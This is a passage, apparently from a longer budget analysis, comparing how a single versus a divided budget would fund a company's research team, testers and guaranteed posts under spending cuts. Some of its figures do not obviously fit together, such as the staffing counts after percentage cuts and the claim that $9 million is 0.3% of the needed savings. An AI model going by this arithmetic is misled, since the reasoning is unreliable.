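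| Saving on the team | – | $12 million | $3 million |

With one budget, the head of research has $8 million left for the team, enough to pay only the testers. With the divided budget, the product departments keep the testers and make their savings elsewhere, and the head of research has $1.6 million left for the four posts without a guarantee, enough for one of them. The company then has to find another $9 million, or 0.3% of the savings it needs.

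The guarantee accounts for only part of the difference. If the company broke its promise and the head of research cut funding for all 12 research posts by 60%, there would be money for four, because the product departments would still pay for the testers. But if those departments cut testing as deeply as everything else, they would keep only three testers. The computing contracts also matter, because without them the company could cut everything by 30%, and even the single budget would pay for 14 people, including six long-term researchers.
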